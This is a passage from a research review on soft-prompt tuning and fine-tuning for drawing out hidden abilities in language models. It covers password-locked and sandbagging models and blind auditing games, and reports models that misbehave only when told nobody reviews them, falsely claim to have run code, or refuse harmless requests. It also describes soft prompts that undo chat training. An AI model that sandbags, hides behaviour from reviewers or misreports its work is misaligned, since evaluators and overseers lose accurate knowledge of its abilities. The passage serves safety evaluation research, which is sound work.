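In the chess task, the models predict moves in games from the website Lichess. The 70m model stopped improving at around 512 vectors, while the 160m model was still improving slightly at 1,024. Even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models may have no significant chess ability, only fragments of other skills that help with surface features such as the format of a move. Another possibility is that they have some ability but cannot use it with this notation.

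The number of vectors also understates how many values training could adjust in the pathfinding and chess tasks, where small networks produced the vectors from extra information, such as the two chess players' ratings. Each vector had its own network with a hidden layer of 128 units. For the 160m model, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, 1,024 such networks contain about 102 million trained values. This is far more than in an ordinary soft prompt of that length, although the frozen model still receives only 1,024 vectors for any pair of ratings. Training also used about 28 million tokens of chess data. Even if the model had played well, that would not have been good evidence that it could play before this training.

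### Undoing chat training

Nordby also tested whether a soft prompt could make a chat model behave like the model it came from. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, comes in two versions, a pre-trained one and one trained further as a chat assistant. Nordby tuned soft prompts for both versions on general web text.

| Vectors | Pre-trained version | Chat version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
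| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

Tuning a soft prompt for each version matters because a prompt can lower the loss just by adapting a model to this kind of text. The remaining gap is a better measure of what chat training changed, and a soft prompt of 64 vectors closed about two thirds of it.

Nordby sees this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow and that an input alone can undo it. This evidence is limited, because the gap was very small to begin with and the loss is an average over general text, where chat training may matter little. The prompted chat model still produced far more dialogue than the pre-trained one. Nordby also found it more willing to engage in questionable behaviour, but shows only selected samples and does not measure how often this happened.

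### Limits of the length measure

Nordby argues that soft prompts make it hard for a model to hide an ability, because gradients trained the network and so should also be able to find what it learned. But pre-training changed the network's weights, whereas prompt tuning can change only its input. In Gu and colleagues' few-shot experiments, gradient descent often failed to find a good prompt for T5-XXL, even though there was no reason to suspect that the model was hiding abilities. Nordby acknowledges that failing to elicit a behaviour does not guarantee that the ability is absent.

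The paper lists several practical problems:

- The best training settings may vary with the task and the length of the prompt.
- Longer prompts can take longer to train, so stopping early may make them look worse than they are.
- Very long prompts work only if the model can attend to all the vectors accurately.
- A difference between the training text and the test text can look like a difference in ability.

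Some evidence also suggests that prompt length is not informative on every task. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) trained soft prompts of different lengths for three tasks and found no significant correlation between length and final accuracy. Prompt length cannot distinguish between tasks on which the shortest prompt does as well as the longest.

### Separating format from knowledge

In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) use a short soft prompt to reduce the errors that rigid marking causes. These errors especially affect base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

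In a blog post about the paper, written for the AI company Aleph Alpha, Erkan gives an example from GSM8K. The question is how many seashells a girl has, and the marking program expects the answer, 16, after a row of hash signs. A base model works out 16 but doesn't use the expected format. It then repeats the question, answers 8, and starts again. With a tuned soft prompt, the model writes out the calculation, gives 16 in the right format and stops.

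The method trains 10 vectors on the benchmark's training questions, then tests the model on separate questions. For a model with seven billion weights, the vectors contain about 42,000 values in total. Training uses about 640 examples over 80 steps and takes about a minute and a half. Erkan and colleagues tested the method on seven models and seven datasets.

They tracked two kinds of accuracy during training:

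| | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The correct option has the highest probability | A judge model finds the correct answer anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | The response exactly matches one of the options | The judge model finds that the response has the required format |

Format-following rose to between 90% and 100% after about 40 training steps on multiple-choice tasks and about 80 on open-ended tasks, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. This suggests that the prompts taught the models how to present answers without adding knowledge. However, the researchers chose to stop at 80 steps because this gave the best format-following without a gain in knowledge. The result therefore supports this conclusion only for these settings, and a longer prompt or more training might add knowledge.

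For open-ended questions, both measures depend on the judge, Qwen3-32B. The researchers designed its instructions using examples that people had checked, but the knowledge measure may be biased. A response gets credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, so a base model that answers the same question several times has more chances to be right. This could inflate its knowledge score before tuning. If the tuned model gives only one answer, the loss of these lucky matches could hide a real gain in knowledge.

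The flat knowledge score also means that the judge could already detect most of this knowledge without a tuned prompt. The main benefit of tuning is that a simple program that marks by fixed rules can then detect it more reliably too, so an evaluator may need the soft prompt only if they don't trust the judge.

### Predicting which base model will be best

Developers often train several base models and want to know which one will be best after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training every candidate is expensive. Erkan and colleagues therefore used tuned soft prompts to rank base models and compared this ranking with the ranking of the post-trained versions.

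The researchers compared rankings by counting the fewest swaps of neighbouring models needed to turn one ranking into the other. Without ties, this equals the number of pairs in reversed order, which Kendall's tau is also based on. For example, turning the order A, B, C into C, A, B takes two swaps, because C has to move past both B and A. Seven models form 21 pairs, so the number of swaps ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 21 for opposite ones, and averages 10.5 for random ones.

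Soft-prompted base models predicted the final ranking more reliably than base models with zero or three examples in the prompt. But these baselines were easy to beat because, according to Erkan, the untuned base models scored so close to zero on the benchmarks that the sorting program often fell back on alphabetical order. A more demanding test would compare the soft-prompt ranking with one based on the untuned models' knowledge accuracy.

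### Random weights as a control

A flat knowledge score is one kind of evidence that a prompt elicits an ability rather than teaches it. Another comes from training the same prompt on a model that cannot have the ability. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained prompts on GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. They used prefix-tuning, which is more powerful than ordinary prompt tuning.

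The five tasks involved labelling words and phrases in sentences. The researchers compared the prefix with a probe trained on the model's internal activity. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Prefix, pre-trained | Prefix, random weights | Probe, pre-trained | Probe, random weights | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 13.1 | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
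| Type of phrase | 86.7 | 36.0 | 82.1 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.8 | 15.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Role of a phrase in the sentence | 85.5 | 33.4 | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix learned little more than which label was most common. The probe learned part of most tasks even from the random network, so its success is weaker evidence of what GPT-2 encodes. Li and colleagues concluded that the prefix learns much less on its own than the probe does, and that GPT-2 encodes the grammatical information.

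A second control weakens this conclusion. The researchers gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, so that "brand" might always count as a verb and "is" as an adjective. Pre-training cannot have taught GPT-2 these tags. The prefix still reached 74.5% accuracy with the pre-trained model, compared with 7.7% with random weights and 6.6% for always giving the most common tag.

Training the prefix had thus taught the pre-trained model an arbitrary code that it could not teach the randomly initialised model. Pre-training gives a model useful representations of words, which make new tasks easier to learn and known ones easier to elicit. Failure with random weights therefore shows that a prompt relies on something from pre-training, but not necessarily on the ability the evaluator is testing.

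The amount of training data also matters. Li and colleagues used about 116,000 training examples, and their labels were new symbols with random embeddings, so the prefix had to learn what each symbol stood for even in the ordinary tasks. They acknowledge that the prefix can learn from the training set. Learning can sometimes occur even when the model's weights are random. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts that made an untrained transformer predict coin tosses.

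### Counting trained values and bits

Limiting how much a tuning method can learn is another way to separate elicitation from teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trains a small number of randomly chosen weights and measures how far this closes the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training only 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A set of weights this small cannot store much about a task, which suggests that the model already contained most of what the task required.

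The 50% figure is the upper end of the results, not the average. Part of the gap may also come from how the model formats its answers. If a base model loses most of its points because it formats answers badly, as in Erkan and colleagues' tests, training a few weights could recover those points without revealing much about the model's knowledge or reasoning. The paper calls its approach a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

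These results also suggest that the number of vectors is a coarse measure of distance. In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, even a soft prompt of one vector has 4,096 trained values, far more than 100. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a number in an input vector may not have the same effect as a weight inside the network. An evaluator could still get a finer measure by restricting a soft prompt to a few directions, as Sun and colleagues did to make their gradient-free search manageable.

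*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures information in bits instead of counting trained values. Before training on each example, the program records how surprised the current model is by the correct answer, in bits. It adds up these values and subtracts the total surprise of the final model on the same examples:

excess description length = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | model before example i) − Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | final model)

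For example, suppose two models each see 100 examples and both end up with a surprise of 0.2 bits per example, which would total 20 bits over all 100. The first model's surprise is 4 bits on the first example and 0.2 on each of the other 99, for a total of 23.8 bits and an excess of 3.8. The second improves slowly and averages 1.5 bits per example, for a total of 150 bits and an excess of 130. Their final scores are the same, but the second model had to get much more information from the training data.

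*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when training elicits an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. It also finds that elicitation and teaching have distinct signatures on this measure. The calculation needs only the model's probabilities during training, so in principle it would also work for soft prompts. It would also count information about the answer format and label words, so an evaluator would need to control for those.

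### Comparing closely matched models

Random weights are a poor control because they remove everything that pre-training taught, including the ability under test. A better comparison model would differ only in that ability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, come close to this, although they study behaviours that a model is able to produce but normally doesn't. They use LoRA instead of soft prompts and train only a random fraction of the available values. They then compare the result with training all of them:

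recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction / behaviour score after training everything

One experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B trained to behave badly only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. One version, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a control version that always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, which did not use the trigger, failed to distinguish the five models from their controls.

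The researchers then trained every model on 450 examples of the bad behaviour without the trigger. When they trained 5% of the values, the models with a hidden behaviour learned to show it openly faster than their controls. The useful range was usually 3 to 25%, because neither model learned the behaviour when too few values were trained, and both learned it when all of them were.

The method also works for comparing different behaviours in a single model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. After training 5% of the values, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two.

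The method failed in one case in the five-behaviour experiment. When the researchers trained 5% of the values, a model trained to do only part of a long task did not learn that behaviour noticeably better than the other models did. Kane and colleagues suspect that the task's list format made it harder to learn. They have not compared the method with other auditing techniques under realistic conditions.

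Evaluators could improve soft-prompt tests by comparing the target model with a similar model that lacks the ability being tested, though this approach would itself need testing. A soft prompt that is too short elicits nothing, and one that is too long may teach the behaviour to any model. The evaluator would therefore look for a length at which the target model succeeds and the comparison model fails.

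### Soft prompts for judge models

Soft prompts can also adjust the model that grades the answers. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tuned judges to rate replies from shopping chatbots as people would. The judges gave scores from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers trained prompts of 32 vectors each on 9,615 human-rated examples, using four open models with about one to nine billion weights.

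The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Adding a tuned soft prompt to the written marking instructions improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and rating scale. For example, the smallest Qwen model's alpha on toxicity rose from −0.754 to 0.735. They picked the better of two initialisations using the test data, which inflates the results slightly but cannot explain gains this large.

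Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.539 on toxicity with the short instructions, partly because it applied the scale backwards. Reversing its scores gave 0.391, and giving it the longer guidelines that the human raters used gave 0.644, so much of the original disagreement did not come from an inability to recognise toxic text. The soft prompts did better still, which means some of their benefit went beyond clearer instructions.

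Three further tests examined what the vectors had learned:

- **Untrained vectors.** Random vectors sometimes improved a badly performing judge, apparently because they disrupted its habit of giving nearly every reply the same score. Trained vectors did better in nearly all cases, so most of the gain came from training.
- **No written instructions.** Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly more when the learned vectors replaced the instructions entirely, although this test forced it to choose one of the five scores. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.752 to 0.583 on toxicity.
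- **A different dataset.** The toxicity prompts also improved agreement on ToxiGen, a collection of short texts instead of chatbot replies. The best result was 0.619, for Qwen 3.5 9B.

Janusko and colleagues say the experiments do not settle whether the prompts add information or mainly reorganise what the models already represent. This matters less for a judge than for the model under test, because the judge only has to give correct ratings. But an evaluator cannot read a marking standard that exists only as 32 vectors. Because agreement was weaker on ToxiGen, a judge tuned on one kind of text also needs checking against human ratings before it marks another.

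## Models with known hidden abilities, and what safety evaluators can conclude

When a prompt fails to bring out a dangerous ability, either the model lacks the ability or the prompt was not good enough. How much an evaluator learns from the failure depends on how often the same method succeeds on models that do have the ability. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the method's success rate on models that have it. After a failure:

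P(ability | failure) = p(1 − s) / ( p(1 − s) + 1 − p )

The formula assumes that the method never seems to succeed on a model without the ability. If p is 0.5 and the method works 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 9%. If it works 30% of the time, the probability is still 41%.

Nobody knows s for real dangerous abilities. Measuring it would take a collection of models that have an ability but don't show it. Researchers know of only a few natural cases, so they build such models on purpose.

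### How password-locked models work

Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model and a much weaker one, and proceed in four steps:

1. Both models answer the same kinds of problem.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the strong model on both sets of answers. If a password stands before and after the problem, the training answer is a strong one. If there is no password, it is a weak one.
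3. They test the result with the password to confirm that the strong ability is still there.
4. They try to recover that ability without using the password.

The weak model first learned to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the problems. The table shows the four main tasks and how much training it took to recover most of the hidden performance.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Correct examples needed |
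|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Explaining an error in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Few, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

For strong answers on MMLU, the researchers used the correct labels instead of another model's output.

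### Recovery with and without good examples

Outside MMLU, fine-tuning on 512 examples was not much better than fine-tuning on four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a complete written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise. The number of examples an evaluator needs may therefore depend more on the length of the answers than on how deeply the ability is hidden.

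The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples were answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that is often wrong, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but usually much worse than it did with the password, even with many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety test Anthropic reported in 2024, in which it fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples written by an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 could do better than those examples, the test may have understated its ability.

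Examples from one area often unlocked abilities in other areas. Training on one category of mathematics problem restored performance on the rest, even when each category had its own password. But training on a subject outside the locked set had little effect on the locked tasks.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes a lock easily only because fine-tuning created it. They used small transformers that apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models trained from scratch with the lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

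The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no correct examples. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and after each round the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, but it did worse in mathematics. Pythia 1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produces a correct solution to reward. Reinforcement learning failed completely on a model locked to give random output. It is therefore least reliable when the visible performance is very poor, which may also be when an evaluator is most inclined to conclude that the ability is absent.

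### What these models could show about soft prompts

All of these recovery methods change the model's weights, so the results are not direct evidence about soft prompts. Password-locked models would still suit a test of prompt tuning, because a working prompt certainly exists. Vectors equal to the password's embeddings, placed before and after the problem, would unlock the model. If prompt tuning failed, the cause would be the search or the position of the vectors, not a missing ability. Repeating the test on many locked models would give an estimate of s. No published study seems to have done this.

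Such an estimate might be too optimistic. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts and consider these models poorly suited to testing prompting methods. They also trained the strong behaviour directly, which may make it easier to reach than an ability a model learned incidentally.

More recently, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used different kinds of lock to build 48 locked versions of three models with seven or eight billion weights. Some are only instructed to answer badly, while others are trained to answer well only when given a password. In one group, further training also alters the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing.

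*Activation Flow* (2026) comes closer to prompt tuning because it leaves the weights alone. It uses correct labels and the locked model's internal activity to compute a change that it applies inside the network. With 40 labels, average accuracy on school science questions rose from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and models answering honestly scored 92%. These locks are easy to notice because they push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, a sign that a model imitating a weaker one does not give. To score 5%, a model must be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them.

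### A blind test of prompting and fine-tuning

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models had a lock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld this information from the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (hid an ability during a test) and three that were harmless, and a second team had to tell which were which.

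One sandbagging model, Cedar, was based on Llama 3.3 70B and had learned to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer security exercises in which it could use tools. The first team had also given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They tried solved examples and 16 other system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation), including Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements. They judged only one of the five models correctly. Prompting improved Cedar less than it improved some harmless models, and the testers wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. They did suspect Oak, after a prompt raised its score on the security exercises by eight points.

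In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each task they tried, they trained the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above the level it reached with its password. But the testers ran out of time before training Oak on the security exercises, and they became less suspicious of it. They ended with two correct judgements out of five.

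Later analysis showed that one solution would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so much of the larger gain did not come from removing the lock. Harmless models also improved, one of them by ten points on GPQA Diamond. Most models came close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses, where the computer opponent always plays the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its one example.

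The testers also kept the stage of training that scored highest on the evaluation itself, which introduces selection bias. A score after fine-tuning therefore does not reliably measure what the model could do before. This error is often acceptable for safety purposes, since a model that learns a dangerous task from one example is also a concern if users can fine-tune it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. The study used one team of testers and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too small a sample to give a reliable success rate for any method.

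### What evaluators do and disclose

Taylor and colleagues report the effort behind a failed search in unusual detail, giving the number of prompts, the hours spent and the point at which training began. The testers chose the prompts themselves and tried a broad set on the models, rather than running a search tailored to each one. The hours were spent on a staged exercise, so they do not show how much time UK AISI spends on a model before its release.

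Developers have said more about whether they fine-tune than about how much effort they put into it. By 2024, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all announced plans to use fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests. Outside evaluators often lack the access or the time to do the same.

The conclusions evaluators can draw from a failed search by prompting depend partly on the threat. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. If the concern is that people will misuse a model, testers stand in for those people. If a hundred full-time contractors fail to get dangerous help from the model, that is good evidence that less skilled users with fewer resources would fail too. This evidence holds only until someone publishes better elicitation methods, so developers have to repeat the test.

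The number of testers matters less when the concern is that the model itself behaves differently in tests. A developer can prompt a "helpful-only" version, one trained to help with any request, and argue that this training has removed most causes of underperformance. Redwood Research considers this argument weakest for selective sandbagging, where a model underperforms only on the most important tasks, because the model may never underperform during the training meant to correct it.

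Fine-tuning on the dangerous task deals with that problem if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, and if the training penalises it for doing so. If a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, the training would not correct a model that underperforms only on one of the other five. Training on human-written examples also fails to penalise underperformance if the model can do better than the people who wrote them. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to work like people could make them worse.

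### Pre-trained soft prompts as a safety test

PPT usually made few-shot results on ordinary classification tasks more consistent between seeds. A method that rarely fails by chance would be valuable in safety testing. But no published study appears to have tried PPT-style prompts on a dangerous ability, and tests for such abilities often lack several of the conditions that PPT's success depended on.

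Even the few dozen labelled examples that PPT needs may be hard to find. Correct solutions to dangerous tasks are scarce because experts have to write them and may have good reasons not to. Taylor and colleagues allowed their testers at most 16 examples per task to reflect this difficulty.

It is hard to think of a general pre-training task built from ordinary web text that resembles breaking into a computer system.

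In PPT, the training signal comes from the probability of one label word. In a security exercise, the model may issue dozens of commands and read the results before it succeeds or fails. It could be trained on a recorded solution, but that shows only one route, and the model has to react to whatever its own commands produce.

Ordinary prompt tuning requires access to a model's gradients, which most outside evaluators lack. Nordby thinks soft prompts are most useful inside the companies that develop models and in evaluations those companies authorise. He considers this restriction an advantage because it also keeps the method away from most people who would misuse it.

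The most closely related studies use soft prompts for other purposes. Erkan and colleagues used them to correct answer formats on ordinary benchmarks. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains them to make models safer and reports better results than LoRA on Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. This shows that soft prompts can strongly affect fairly recent chat models, but making a model more cautious is much simpler than getting it to complete a long technical task.

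*The Safety Reminder* (2025) does something similar for models that process images. It found that the first word after the soft prompt could determine the whole response. If the model began with "I" or "As", it often refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A tuned prompt can score well by triggering a fixed response, so evaluators also need test cases in which that response is wrong.

Soft prompts can also make a model seem to have an ability or knowledge that it lacks. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined tests of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model. They used facts about invented authors and trained a separate soft prompt for each answer. The table gives the average number of soft-prompt vectors needed to make the model produce the answer.

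| Version of the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on them, then made to unlearn them (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The models that had never seen the facts were as easy to prompt as those that had, so the answers must have come from the soft prompts. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with random strings. One vector was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. This is less surprising given how much information a vector can hold. Each random character, drawn from a set of 94, carries about 6.6 bits, so 150 of them need about 1,000 bits, while a vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 adjustable numbers.

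The test went wrong because it trained and scored each prompt on the same answer. Scoring on fresh questions avoids this error. Prompt length may also be an unreliable measure of how accessible a behaviour is. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 training steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

### How much restarting helps

Without a suitable pre-trained prompt, an evaluator can train several soft prompts from different random starts. Chen and colleagues did this when a run stalled, and no string needed more than ten restarts. The PPT pilot allows a rough estimate of how much restarting would help on a task with few examples. On SST-2, random starts averaged 70.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 15.5. Suppose the evaluator counts a run as successful if its accuracy is above 80%. If the results followed a normal distribution:

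(80 − 70.5) / 15.5 = 0.61 standard deviations above the mean

P(one run succeeds) ≈ 0.27

P(at least one of five succeeds) ≈ 1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.79

Ten runs would raise the chance to about 96%. Under the formula at the start of this section, an evaluator who initially put the probability that the model has the ability at 50% would lower it to 42% after one failed run and to 17% after five.

The approximation is crude for several reasons:

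- A normal distribution with these values puts about 3% of runs above 100% accuracy, which is impossible, and 9% below 50%, which is unlikely on a balanced two-class task.
- The real results may fall into two groups, with some prompts near guessing and others good, instead of clustering around 70%.
- The mean comes from only five runs and is uncertain by about 7 points. Moving it by that much in either direction changes the chance for one run to 14% or 44%, and the chance for five runs to 54% or 94%.
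- The calculation treats runs as independent. Prompts trained on the same 32 examples may fail together if those examples are unrepresentative.

The evaluator can also only estimate a prompt's true accuracy. With 32 held-out examples, a prompt that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of five scores is likely to be partly luck, so the prompt that earned it needs a final test on fresh questions. Luck is more of a problem for measuring how good the model is than for showing that it can do the task at all. Random guessing would get at least 26 of 32 two-class examples right less than once in 3,000 tries.

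Restarting corrects only for an unlucky start. It would probably not have helped the T5 models in Lester and colleagues' experiments that kept scoring zero because of their pre-training. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability cannot look up the average and spread in advance. Consistent failure could mean that the ability is absent or that every run has the same fault.

### Setting fine-tuning against soft prompts

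Nordby has proposed a contest that could help distinguish between these explanations. One side would use LoRA or another form of fine-tuning to block an unwanted behaviour while keeping the model useful. The other side would train a group of large soft prompts to bring the behaviour back. The contest would test whether any fine-tuning can block every such prompt.

Password-locked models would make the result easier to interpret. One team would train a model to show an ability only when given a secret trigger, and a referee would use the trigger to confirm that the model still had the ability. A second team, without knowing the trigger, would train prompts of several lengths from many starting points, with a fixed budget for tuning the learning rate and other settings.

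If the soft prompts failed while the trigger still worked, the method would have missed an ability that was accessible through the input, which would be a serious objection to relying on it in safety tests. If the soft prompts succeeded against many kinds of lock, evaluators could estimate s and would have more reason to take a failure on a new model seriously, at least for similar tasks and models. The locks would have to include some that make the model imitate a weaker one, like Cedar's, and some that affect only one kind of task, like Oak's.

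To guard against false successes, the contest would also need fresh test questions and a comparison model that never had the ability.

Nordby argues that if large soft prompts can't make a model behave badly, users of a chat interface will find it very hard to do so. The PPT experiments give a reason for caution about this argument, because adding a hand-written template greatly improved randomly initialised soft prompts on BoolQ. A few words of ordinary text produced an improvement that training alone had not found, so the side trying to elicit the behaviour should be allowed to combine learned vectors with written instructions.
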